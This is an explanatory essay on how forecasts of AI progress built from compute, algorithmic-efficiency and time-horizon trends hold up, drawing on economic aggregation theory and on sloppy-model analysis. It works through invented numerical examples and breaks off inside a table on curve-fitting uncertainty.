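# How well forecasts of AI progress built on a few broad trends hold up against the detail they leave out

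## How a few trends become a forecast

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing nearly all intellectual work as well as a human professional. Many use a few broad trends: how much computation developers use to train their largest systems, how fast training methods improve, and sometimes a single score for what the systems can do. They extend these trends to find the year when they cross a threshold.

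A forecast of this type comes from a coarse model, which describes AI progress by a few totals or averages instead of their parts. Omitted detail is any variation within those totals that the model does not track. For instance, such a model treats compute as one number, though it covers several generations of chips that different companies use for different purposes. Whether leaving this out makes the forecast less accurate depends on how the totals enter the calculation.

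### From dollars to effective compute

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on a large body of data. Training compute is the number of those operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers). Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the best-known forecast of this kind.

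The compute used in a training run equals the money spent on chips, times the computing speed each dollar buys, times the length of the run. In an invented example, a developer spends $300 million on 10,000 chips at $30,000 each. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster performs 10¹⁹, and a run of 100 days (8.6 million seconds) comes to about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Real runs fall short of this because chips never work at full speed the whole time. Some forecasters use only two factors. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, multiplies dollars by FLOP per dollar. The dollar figure then accounts for the length of the run, since a longer run on the same chips costs more.

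Because the factors multiply together, so do the multiples by which they grow each year. The research organisation Epoch AI has split the growth of training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41x a year), more chips (1.69x) and longer runs (1.53x), counting chips instead of dollars. These multiply to about 3.6x a year, which is lower than Epoch's direct estimate of 4.2x (80% range 3.7x to 4.6x). Epoch attributes the difference to gaps in the data, since many models lack a figure for at least one factor. It also left out a fourth factor, the share of their full speed that chips reach in practice, because only 22 models had an estimate and the trend was slight.

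The remaining ingredient is algorithmic progress, the yearly factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the FLOP, a forecaster can treat the discovery as if the developer had bought twice as many chips. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this algorithmic efficiency. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software of 2020.

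This way of counting is convenient, but it relies on a strong assumption, which Davidson states explicitly. It assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to reach the target with 2020 methods, and that new ideas only reduce that amount. It therefore can't represent a discovery that makes possible something no amount of compute could have achieved before.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies three estimates of current yearly growth: 1.5x for cheaper computation, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms. The product is 11.25x, which the report rounds down to 10x. The report adds that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound, so the true figure could be well above or below 10x.

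### The date formula

Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP, and a forecaster believes that the target capability would take 10³² with today's algorithms. The gap is a factor of a million, or six powers of ten. Write D for the gap in powers of ten and g for the yearly growth of effective compute, also in powers of ten (the base-10 logarithm of the yearly multiple). The time until the target is then

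T = D / g

Growth of 10x a year is one power of ten a year, so a gap of six powers of ten takes six years to close. Growth of 4x a year is 0.60 powers of ten, so the same gap takes ten years. Using logarithms also means that trends can be added instead of multiplied. The three rates of Genewein and colleagues become 0.18, 0.40 and 0.48, which add up to 1.05 powers of ten a year. If growth varies over time, g is its average over the period. Davidson describes his own method the same way, as distance divided by average speed.

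| Growth of effective compute | g | Years to cross six powers of ten | Years added by one more power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 0.18 | 34.1 | 5.7 |
| 3x a year | 0.48 | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| 4x a year | 0.60 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| 10x a year | 1.00 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The last column shows that misjudging the requirement by a factor of ten moves the date by only 1.7 years when effective compute grows 4x a year. The effect of an error in the growth rate depends on how far away the target is. If growth turns out to be 3x instead of 4x, a gap of six powers of ten takes 2.6 years longer to close, and a gap of twelve takes 5.2 years longer. If D is the gap in powers of ten and g is the number of powers of ten gained per year, an error in D shifts the date by 1/g years per power of ten, whatever the size of the gap. A small error in g shifts the date by D/g² times the error, so the shift increases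 with the gap.

The elasticity of T with respect to an input is the percentage change in T when that input rises by 1% and the other stays fixed. It is 1 for D and −1 for g, so equal percentage changes in the two inputs matter equally. The growth rate matters more in practice because forecasters' uncertainty about it is larger in percentage terms. A tenfold error in the requirement changes a gap of six orders of magnitude by one sixth, while disagreement over whether effective compute grows 3x or 10x a year changes g, and therefore the waiting time, by a factor of about two. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds this pattern in Cotra's forecast, where the much-disputed guesses about the requirement hardly moved the date and a low figure for algorithmic progress moved it a great deal.

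Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the opposite claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They call the sensitivity of these models to their parameters extreme, and write that modest changes in estimates of biological efficiency can shift the date by decades. The table suggests that both claims can be right, because an error in the requirement shifts the date more when growth is slower. At 4x growth a year, the requirement has to be wrong by twelve powers of ten to shift the date by twenty years. At 1.5x, roughly the rate if only the price of computation keeps improving, an error of three and a half powers of ten is enough.

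Modellers expect growth to slow. In Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model, growth in spending fades as the cost of one training run approaches a ceiling, set as a share of world output. Epoch ran the model many times with values drawn from ranges, and the arrival dates had a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The ceiling helps to explain the long tail of late dates. In runs where spending levelled off before the requirement was within reach, each further tenfold increase took many more years. Epoch presented the result as an illustration of what extrapolation gives, not as its overall view.

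Doubling both D and g leaves the forecast date unchanged. Modellers call a combination of parameters stiff if the output depends on it strongly and sloppy if the output hardly depends on it. Here the ratio of D to g is stiff, while their overall size at a fixed ratio is sloppy. The split of g among its sources is also sloppy, because a forecaster can credit growth to cheaper chips or to bigger budgets without changing the date, provided that the sum stays the same.

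### The family of models

The main models differ in how they set the requirement and in whether they let growth vary.

- Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), sets the requirement by comparison with the human brain and with biological evolution, and put the arrival of AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution around the 2050s.
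- Davidson's takeoff model of 2023 keeps Cotra's range of requirements but adds larger budgets and the feedback by which partly capable AI speeds up research, which brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043.
- Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also of 2023, derives the requirement from a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a language model's prediction error to its size and its training data.
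- GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, joins a compute-based forecast of AI capability to a model of the economy in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks.
- The AI Futures Model of December 2025, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues describe in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), sets the requirement by extrapolating AI performance on long coding tasks, and then simulates how AI speeds up AI research.
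- Plain extrapolation of time horizons skips the inputs and extends a trend in performance directly.

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth in more recent data. The date formula applies here too, with doublings in place of powers of ten. Going from a horizon of one hour to one of a working month (about 167 hours) takes 7.4 doublings, which is 4.3 years if each doubling takes seven months and 2.5 years if each takes four. Other forecasters measure performance with a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises each AI model's results on many tests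 in one number.

### Three ways to be wrong

A forecaster can put a wrong number into the right equation. This is the most familiar error and the easiest to look for. Sensitivity analysis varies a model's assumptions to show where a wrong number would change the result. A backtest runs the model on data up to a past date and compares its forecast with what followed, which can show that a number was wrong.

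The equation itself may be at fault, which modellers call structural error. Davidson's work gives a good measure of how much this can matter. He asked how long AI would take to get from being able to automate 20% of intellectual tasks to being able to automate all of them, and his best guess for the gap was four powers of ten. In a simple version without any help from AI, effective compute grew by an average of 0.5 powers of ten a year, so the answer was eight years. A more careful treatment of human investment, with more bottlenecks, raised it to about twelve. Letting AI automate part of the research and of the economy then cut it to about five. The gap stayed at four powers of ten throughout, and the equations alone moved the answer by seven years. (When he drew the inputs from ranges instead of fixing them, the median fell again, to about three years, partly because the draws favoured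 smaller gaps.)

The AI Futures Model team's forecast for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later between April and December 2025. The team attributes more of the change to better modelling of automated research than to new evidence about AI.

These forecasts often make two structural assumptions. The first is a constant g, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth in AI capability that speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. The second is that compute and algorithmic efficiency can simply be multiplied together. This treats them as substitutes, so half the compute with algorithms twice as good gives the same result. If better algorithms only come from large experiments, the two are closer to complements, meaning that a shortage of either limits what the other can contribute.

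A forecast can also go wrong when its numbers fit the past and its equation is sound, because the make-up of a total can change. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It also argues that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. Without the 1.53x a year from longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2x a year to 2.7x. With no algorithmic progress, a gap of six powers of ten would then take almost 14 years to close instead of just under ten. Developers may well make up the difference by buying more chips, in which case the total would keep growing as before. Either way, the limit on training time can't be seen from the record of total compute alone.

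Every coarse model omits detail, so omitting it doesn't by itself count against a forecast. A forecast is robust if it changes little when the omitted detail is put back or varied within plausible limits, and fragile if it changes a lot. Some details clearly cancel out. If spending grows 2x a year instead of the 2.5x the forecaster assumed, but computation per dollar improves 1.875x a year instead of 1.5x, total computation still grows 3.75x a year and the forecast date doesn't change. The effect of leaving out data is harder to judge. Davidson omits training data, and Kokotajlo and colleagues implicitly assume that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. This does no harm as long as data does keep pace, but Lifland suspects that modelling it properly would make the forecast dates a bit later.

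Sarma and colleagues give reasons both to trust such models and to doubt them. The models rest on measurable quantities, and building them requires forecasters to state their assumptions. But nobody has demonstrated the assumption that a given amount of compute leads to human-level ability, and the models represent it with a single number, D. In practice, forecasters need to find out which omitted details cancel out and which do not.

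## When a total can stand in for its parts

Models of economic growth usually reduce a national economy's millions of different workers, machines and products to one figure each for labour, capital and output. Since the 1940s, economists have worked out when such totals can replace the detail exactly, when they can do so only approximately, and when they can't. These results apply equally to totals like "compute" or "research effort", because the mathematics is the same whatever is being added up.

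### Separability

A production function is a formula for the output that a producer gets from given amounts of inputs. Suppose output F depends on three inputs, x, y and z, and a modeller wants to replace x and y with a single number. The modeller loses nothing by this if the function has the form

F(x, y, z) = G(h(x, y), z)

where h(x, y) is the single number and G turns it, together with z, into output. The economist Wassily Leontief showed in 1947 that this form exists only if the trade-off between x and y doesn't depend on z. The trade-off is the amount of y that makes up for losing one unit of x, or in symbols (∂F/∂x) / (∂F/∂y). Economists call x and y separable from z when they meet this condition.

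A single number can't stand in for researchers and compute if the exchange rate between them depends on something the number leaves out. In an invented example, the pace of AI research equals the number of researchers plus the amount of experimental compute times a weight. The weight rises from 1 to 3 as algorithms improve, because the remaining discoveries need larger experiments. At the start, a lab with 100 researchers and 50 units of compute progresses as fast as a lab with 50 researchers and 100 units, since both score 150. Any combined number that predicts progress must therefore be the same for both labs. Once the weight reaches 3, the first lab scores 250 and the second scores 350, so the combined number is wrong for at least one of them. Measuring researchers and compute more accurately wouldn't help, because the exchange rate also depends on the state of algorithms.

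Effective compute relies on the same condition, because it assumes that the trade-off between training compute and algorithmic efficiency doesn't depend on how much training data the developer has.

Combining one input across many producers into a single total requires more than separability within each producer. Franklin Fisher, an economist at MIT, worked out the conditions in papers from the 1960s onwards. In his basic case, each firm keeps its own machines, while workers go wherever they add most to total output. With constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles the output), the machines add up to a single stock of capital only if all firms have the same production function, except that one firm's machine may be equivalent to a fixed number of another's.

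For example, two labs might each have 100 chips, but one lab's chips are newer and each does the work of three old ones. Each lab's output is the square root of the product of its researchers and its chips, counted in old-chip equivalents. The labs share 100 researchers. The best split sends 25 to the lab with old chips and 75 to the lab with new ones, which gives outputs of 50 and 150. A forecaster who knows only the totals, 400 old-chip equivalents and 100 researchers, gets the same combined output, √(400 × 100) = 200. Splitting the researchers evenly would lower the output only to 193, so the forecast from totals is still close when the allocation is fairly bad. But the totals are not enough if the labs differ in how heavily they rely on chips, because the number of chips at one lab that are worth one chip at the other then depends on how many researchers there are to share, so there is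 no fixed exchange rate.

Fisher's conditions for combining different kinds of labour into one total are just as strict, because at given wages every firm would have to hire the different kinds of worker in the same proportions. Felipe and Fisher (2003) surveyed this literature in *Aggregation in Production Functions* to make applied economists aware of its "insurmountable aggregation problems".

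Aggregate production functions often fit the data anyway. In 1971, Fisher published simulations of economies whose firms broke his conditions. A simple aggregate function still predicted wages well as long as labour's share of income happened to stay roughly constant. A good fit to the past is therefore weak evidence that a merged quantity exists. The function can still be useful for forecasting if whatever kept labour's share steady continues to do so.

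### Cost shares as weights

Few real totals meet the exact conditions. For small changes, though, a modeller can manage with much less, because prices provide the necessary information. A lab that wants the most research for its money will shift its budget until the last dollar brings the same gain wherever the lab spends it. Suppose the lab spends 40% of its budget on researchers. Hiring 1% more of them costs 0.4% of the budget, so it should bring the same gain as spending that 0.4% any other way. With constant returns, a budget 0.4% larger buys 0.4% more output. The elasticity of output with respect to researchers is therefore 0.4, the same as their share of costs.

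The growth of the total is then

g = S₁g₁ + S₂g₂ + S₃g₃ + …

where each S is an input's cost share and each g is a growth rate, measured as the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. In an invented example, a lab spends 30% of its budget on researchers, 60% on experimental compute and 10% on running AI models that do research. In one year these inputs grow 2x, 3x and 10x. The weighted sum is 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 1.10, which means that the total roughly triples. The modeller needs no production function to work this out, only accounts.

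In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a similar result for a whole economy. If markets work efficiently, a small rise in one industry's productivity raises total output by that rise multiplied by the industry's sales, including sales to other businesses, divided by gross domestic product (GDP). For an industry whose sales come to 3% of GDP, a 1% rise in productivity raises total output by 0.03%. It doesn't matter who the industry's customers are or how easily they could do without it, because its sales already reflect its importance, at least for a small change.

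### One number for research effort

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the cost-share rule to AI research itself to study whether AI systems that help improve AI could set off a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms come from human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute that runs AI models as researchers (inference compute). They combine these inputs into a single quantity, research effort, whose growth rate is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending.

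Merging human and AI research effort into one total helps forecasters work around a lack of data. Labs have only recently begun to use AI models as researchers, so there is little record of how much algorithmic progress AI research effort produces. The record for human research goes back years, and forecasters can use it to estimate the figure for AI if all kinds of effort turn into progress in the same way.

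Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading labs grows 2x to 3x a year and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3x. For their calculation, they assume that researchers and experimental compute both grow 3x a year. The growth rate of research effort is an average of these two rates, weighted by spending shares, so it is also 3x whatever the shares are. They take algorithmic efficiency to have grown 3x a year too, which makes the return to research effort about 1, meaning that a 1% rise in effort goes with about a 1% rise in efficiency.

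If researchers instead accounted for half of the budget and their number only doubled each year, effort would grow 2.4x and the return would be about 1.2. So the estimate doesn't depend much on the budget shares as long as the inputs grow at similar rates.

Better estimates would require the shares themselves, but outsiders know little about them. By one 2024 estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. By another, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share that goes to inference for research.

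They also describe avoiding this problem by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. But calculating the price index also requires each input's share of spending. Suppose spending triples in a year while wages rise 10% and compute gets 30% cheaper. If labs split their spending equally between researchers and compute, research effort grows 3.4x. If 90% goes to compute, effort grows 4.1x.

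The rule also assumes that labs minimise their costs. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even if labs don't, the cost shares still reflect what they believe each input is worth. That helps if the labs are roughly right, but less so when a lab can't buy what it wants. A lab that would pay for twice as many chips but has to wait for delivery spends less on them than their value would justify, so the cost share understates how much additional chips would help.

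Separability is the most demanding assumption here. Cunningham and colleagues define it as requiring all research inputs to interact with the existing stock of algorithms in the same way. Ideas may well get harder to find as algorithms improve, but this must reduce the value of a researcher, an experiment and an AI model's work by the same proportion. If later discoveries depend more on large experiments than earlier ones did, estimates based on the record of human research will be wrong for AI researchers who have to share a limited supply of experimental compute.

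### Small changes and large ones

The cost-share rule applies to small changes from the present situation. How well it works for larger changes depends on how easily the inputs can replace each other, which a forecaster can't determine from today's cost shares.

If two inputs start with equal cost shares and only one grows, the effect on output depends on how they combine. Under a Cobb–Douglas rule with equal weights, output is the geometric mean of the inputs, √(xy), and each input keeps a weight of one half however much it grows. Under a harmonic mean, output is 2 / (1/x + 1/y), and the scarcer input increasingly determines output. At the start, the cost-share rule gives the same prediction for both, that a 10% rise in one input raises output by about 5%. This is nearly right, since output rises 4.9% under Cobb–Douglas and 4.8% under the harmonic mean.

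| One input multiplied by | Output, Cobb–Douglas | Output, harmonic mean | Elasticity of output to the growing input, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.049 | 1.048 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| 27 | 5.20 | 1.93 | 0.04 |
| 81 | 9.00 | 1.98 | 0.01 |

After one input triples four times, an 81-fold increase, the two rules give outputs of 9x and 1.98x. Under the harmonic mean, output can never reach 2x while the other input stays fixed. An 81-fold increase is realistic for AI. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has been growing 4.2x a year, and at that rate the increase would take about three years.

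Cunningham and colleagues apply the harmonic mean to AI development by considering a system that needs two algorithms, both of which use compute. If each uses half the compute and researchers make one 81 times as efficient, total compute falls to 50.6% of what it was, so the system becomes 1.98 times as efficient overall. They expect AI to be better at improving some algorithms than others, which they conclude could produce a "growth spurt" that stalls unless AI also starts to improve the rest.

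Hulten's theorem has the same limit. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended it beyond small changes. They found that the details it leaves out, such as how easily goods replace each other and how industries supply one another, matter again once the changes are large. A modeller can read their combined effect from the change in an industry's sales share. If λ is the share at the start and Δa is the change in the logarithm of the industry's productivity, the change in the logarithm of total output is approximately

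λ × Δa + ½ × (dλ/da) × (Δa)²

where dλ/da is the rate at which the share changes with productivity. Hulten's theorem gives the first term. Adding the second amounts to using the average of the share before and after the change instead of the share before it.

A plain-language account of this work in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* compares the American electricity industry with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 3% of GDP, so by Hulten's theorem, halving productivity in either would cut total output by about 2%. Suppose, with invented figures, that people kept buying electricity at almost any price, so its share rose to 12%. The average of its shares before and after would be 7.5%, and output would fall about 5%. Walmart's customers could shop elsewhere, so suppose its share fell to 1%. The average would then be 2%, and output would fall only 1.4%.

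Forecasters can watch each input's share of costs. If an input grows quickly while its share falls, the other inputs are probably limiting its effect, and its past contribution overstates what more of it will add. If the share stays constant, Cobb–Douglas is a reasonable guess. The signal is clear only if prices can move freely, because a bottleneck raises the scarce input's share by making it more expensive.

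Past growth alone often can't show which rule applies. If both inputs grow 81-fold, output grows 81-fold under any rule with constant returns, including Cobb–Douglas and the harmonic mean. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, researchers and experimental compute have grown at about the same rate, so a total made from them would have fitted the record well whichever rule was true. The rules give different results only when one input starts to grow faster than the other, as would happen if AI models took over much of the research while the number of human researchers or experimental compute lagged behind.

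That may already have begun. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If this inference rose from 0.1% to 10% of all research spending, with prices and total spending unchanged, the increase would add 0.5% to research effort when weighted by the starting share and 58% when weighted by the final share. The true contribution is somewhere in between, and calculating it requires knowing how the share changed over the six months.

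Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their own estimate, partly because the algorithmic progress they compare it with dates from before the change. Matching the periods is sensible, but it means their total reflects research as it was before AI models did much of it.

A direct test would vary the inputs separately. The easiest version that Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. With equal cost shares, doubling one input gives 1.41x the progress under Cobb–Douglas and 1.33x under the harmonic mean, and few managers could estimate their own progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. Asking about ten times the compute would separate the rules better, since the answers would be 3.2x and 1.8x, but managers have less experience with changes that large.

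### When variation averages out

Some omitted detail is only random variation. One lab's bad year can offset another's good one, so a forecaster who tracks their total may not need to know about either. How much of the variation cancels out depends on the sizes of the parts.

Suppose that the growth of each part varies independently with the same standard deviation s, a measure of how far it typically strays from its average. If the parts make up shares w₁, w₂ and so on of the total, the growth of the total has a standard deviation of

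s × √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

With a hundred equal parts, the square root is 0.1, so the total varies a tenth as much as each part does. If one part has half the weight and 99 others share the rest equally, the square root is just over 0.5, and adding more small parts can't bring it below 0.5.

Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, applied this reasoning to business cycles. He showed that the ups and downs of single firms need not cancel out in a large economy if the distribution of firm sizes has a fat tail, meaning that very large firms are much more common than a bell curve would allow. Economists had commonly assumed that they would, and so that only shocks common to all firms could explain booms and recessions. American firm sizes have a fat-tailed distribution, and the movements of the largest 100 firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in the country's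 output growth.

A fat tail in firm sizes makes the total vary much more. In an economy of a million equal firms, the total varies only a thousandth as much as a single firm. If the second-largest firm is instead half the size of the largest, the third-largest a third the size of the largest, and so on, the total varies about 9% as much as a single firm, or almost ninety times as much as with equal firms.

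The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. An article on the economics site VoxEU reports evidence that more concentrated industries contribute more than others to fluctuations in the whole economy, which fits the formula. Leading AI development is also concentrated. A handful of companies train the largest models, and a few innovations may account for most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency. Forecasters therefore can't count on the ups and downs of individual companies or innovations to average out in the total.

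Variation that affects all the parts at once doesn't average out. If the growth rates of a hundred equal parts have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, the total varies about half as much as each part does, the same as if the parts were independent and one of them made up half the total. Labs that buy their chips from the same supplier and learn from the same published papers are likely to have good and bad years together.

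The same arithmetic applies to averaging over time, which often helps forecasters. A coarse model can ignore good and bad years much more safely than it can ignore something that changes the trend itself. Suppose effective compute grows by 0.6 powers of ten in a typical year, with independent yearly variation of 0.2. Over ten years the expected gain is 6 powers of ten, with a standard deviation of 0.63, so the date when compute crosses a threshold six powers of ten away shifts by only about a year. If growth is instead 0.2 lower than forecast every year, reaching the threshold takes fifteen years instead of ten.

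### Weakly linked blocks

The averaging formula assumes independent parts, but the parts of a real system usually influence each other. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied systems whose parts form blocks, with strong links inside each block and weak links between blocks. They called such systems nearly decomposable. In the short run, a modeller can treat each block as if the others didn't exist. Once the parts inside each block have settled into a steady relation to one another, a single number per block is enough to describe how the blocks affect each other.

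Suppose two countries each have several AI labs, and new methods spread quickly between labs in the same country but slowly across the border. Each month, half of any difference between labs in one country disappears, but only 2% of the difference between the countries does. After six months, less than 2% of the initial differences within each country remains, so one number per country describes the labs well. The gap between the countries is still 89% of its original size, so a forecaster looking a few months ahead can ignore the link between them. After ten years, only 9% of the gap remains. A model that treated the countries as separate would then be badly wrong, even though the link is no stronger than at the start.

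As a rule of thumb, a link that closes 2% of a gap each month begins to matter after about 50 months, and one that closes 0.2% after about 500. Whether a modeller can leave out a link therefore depends on the length of the forecast as well as the link's strength. Courtois's *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (1975) gives a more precise estimate of the method's accuracy, based on the strongest coupling between blocks and on properties of the blocks themselves. It also derives a correction that reduces the error to the order of the coupling squared. For a coupling of 0.02, this reduces the error from the order of 0.02 to the order of 0.0004.

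Weak links matter sooner when one block grows much faster than another. Suppose one quantity starts at 100 and grows 10% a year by itself, while another starts at 1 and triples every year. Each year, the slow quantity also gains an amount equal to 1% of the fast one. After five years these gains, with their own growth, make up 0.8% of the slow quantity, and after ten years they make up 55%. A model that left out the link would pass almost any test on the first five years of data. AI's contribution to AI research could follow a similar path if it starts small and grows faster than the human contribution.

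## Why most parameters hardly matter, and when an ignored one decides the forecast

Some models predict well even though nobody knows the values of most of their parameters. Brown and colleagues built one to describe how cells respond to growth factors, proteins that stimulate cells to grow. It had 48 unknown parameters, mostly the speeds of chemical reactions, and they fitted it to only 63 measurements. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the fit left the parameters uncertain by factors of 50 to a million. The model still correctly predicted the results of new experiments.

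AI forecasters could replace a single rate of algorithmic progress with separate rates for dozens of techniques, but they would know few of those rates well. If the forecast depends on only a few combinations of those rates, the coarser model loses little accuracy by leaving out the rest.

### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, explain the effect with a sum of decaying quantities. Suppose a sample contains one unit each of two radioactive substances, and an instrument measures only how much remains in total. After t hours this is

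y = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two decay rates. If both rates are 1 per hour, 0.736 units remain after an hour. Rates of 0.8 and 1.2 leave 0.751 units, which is only 2% more, because the slower decay of one substance makes up for the faster decay of the other. Raising both rates to 1.2 leaves 0.602 units, or 18% less. The measurement therefore gives a good estimate of the sum of the rates and a poor estimate of the difference between them.

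The Fisher information matrix expresses this for any number of parameters. It is a square table with a row and a column for each parameter, and it measures how much the model's predictions change, relative to the noise in the data, when the parameters change slightly. For readings with independent noise of size σ, the entry for parameters i and j is

Iᵢⱼ = sum over all readings of (∂y/∂θᵢ) × (∂y/∂θⱼ) / σ²

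Each diagonal entry measures how sensitive the predictions are to one parameter. An off-diagonal entry is large when two parameters affect the predictions in similar ways, which makes their effects hard to tell apart.

The eigenvectors of the matrix are combinations of parameters that the data constrain independently. The data determine a combination with eigenvalue λ to within a standard error (the typical error in an estimate) of 1/√λ. Stiff combinations have large eigenvalues and sloppy ones have small ones. In the radioactive sample with equal rates, all four entries of the matrix equal A. The combination that raises both rates equally then has an eigenvalue of 2A, and the one that raises one rate and lowers the other by the same amount has an eigenvalue of 0.

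In models with many parameters, the eigenvalues typically fall by a roughly constant factor from one parameter combination to the next. Transtrum and colleagues cite seventeen systems biology models with this pattern, as well as models of insect flight and particle accelerators. The eigenvalues often span many powers of ten, so a few combinations determine nearly all of the model's predictions, but no clear boundary separates the combinations that matter from those that don't.

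The eigenvalues also depend on units, so switching a rate from hertz to kilohertz changes them without changing any prediction. Modellers can reduce this problem by using the logarithms of the parameters, so that they compare percentage changes. They can also measure how far the predictions move when a combination of parameters goes to its extremes, which doesn't depend on units.

Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, attribute this pattern to the smoothness of a model's predictions. If the predictions change smoothly over time, those at a few points largely determine the ones in between. Additional parameters can then make only smaller and smaller differences, however many the model has.

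### What coarse observation hides

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) studies how the pattern arises in two models that physicists already understood well. The first describes diffusion, the gradual spreading of particles, such as ink in water. Particles start at one point on a line, and at each step they stay put or hop up to three places left or right. Seven parameters give the probabilities of these moves.

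After a single step, an observer can work out each parameter separately from the number of particles at each place, and all seven eigenvalues are equal. After several steps, the eigenvalues spread over many powers of ten. The stiffest combination of parameters is the rate at which the total number of particles changes, followed by their average drift and then by how quickly they spread out. The remaining combinations describe finer features of the distribution's shape, such as its lopsidedness, and become harder to measure with every step.

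An invented example shows why most parameters hardly matter. Under one rule, a particle is equally likely to make any of seven moves, from three places left to three places right, including staying put. Under another, it always hops exactly two places, left or right with equal probability. The rules look different after one step, but under both, the average move is zero and the variance per step is 4. After 100 steps, both produce a cloud of particles with a standard deviation of 20 places. Someone who sees only the cloud's rough shape can't tell which rule produced it, and doesn't need to know the rule to predict how the cloud will spread.

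The second was the Ising model of a magnet, in which each site on a grid points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. Machta and colleagues gave it thirteen parameters, for an external magnetic field and the strength of the links between nearby sites. They simulated a grid of 64 by 64 sites at the critical temperature, above which a magnet loses its magnetism. Then they repeatedly discarded half of the remaining sites and recalculated the eigenvalues. Two combinations of parameters, the strength of the field and the distance from the critical temperature, stayed almost as easy to measure as before. The eigenvalues of the other combinations shrank each time.

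Both models became sloppy only when the observations were too coarse to show every detail, so whether a parameter matters depends on the question as well as the system. This supports using coarse models for coarse questions. For example, forecasting total effective compute takes less detail than forecasting which lab will train the largest model.

The physical models also benefit from a large gap between scales, which AI forecasters probably lack. A cloud of diffusing particles results from a vast number of tiny hops, and the gap between the size of a hop and the size of the cloud makes the details disappear. Machta and colleagues point out that many other fields have no such gap, although their models are often sloppy too. A ten-year forecast of AI covers only a modest number of model generations, so a single unusual generation may still noticeably change the overall result.

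### When the forecast depends on something else

Poorly known parameters do little harm if the forecast depends on the same stiff parameter combinations as the data. Transtrum and colleagues give this as the condition for a sloppy model to predict well, and they describe such models as interpolating between observations. AI forecasters extrapolate beyond their observations, where this condition can easily fail.

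In the radioactive sample, ignoring the difference between the two substances' decay rates hardly changes the fit to the early data but makes the forecast far too low. During the first hour, rates of 0.8 and 1.2 per hour give nearly the same readings as two rates of 1. After ten hours, they leave 3.8 times as much material, nearly all of it the slower-decaying substance.

A forecaster can check the condition by calculating how much each combination contributes to the uncertainty of the forecast. If the forecast changes by h for each unit of a combination whose eigenvalue is λ, then

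variance of the forecast = h₁²/λ₁ + h₂²/λ₂ + h₃²/λ₃ + …

A sloppy parameter combination is harmless if its h is also small, but even a fairly stiff one can dominate the result if its h is large enough.

Suppose a forecaster has seven yearly readings of some measure of AI progress, expressed in doublings, and each has independent noise of half a doubling. The forecaster fits the curve

y = a + bt + c(t² − 4)

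where t is the number of years since the middle reading, so it runs from −3 to 3. The parameter a is the average level, b is the slope and c is the curvature, which is positive if growth is speeding up. Subtracting 4, the average of t² over the seven readings, makes the three estimates independent of each other.

| Parameter | Standard error | Resulting shift at the last reading | Resulting shift six years later |
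|---|---|---|---|
| Level, a | 0.19 doublings | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Slope, b | 0.094 doublings per year | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Curvature, c | 0.055 doublings per year² | 0.27 | 4.20 |

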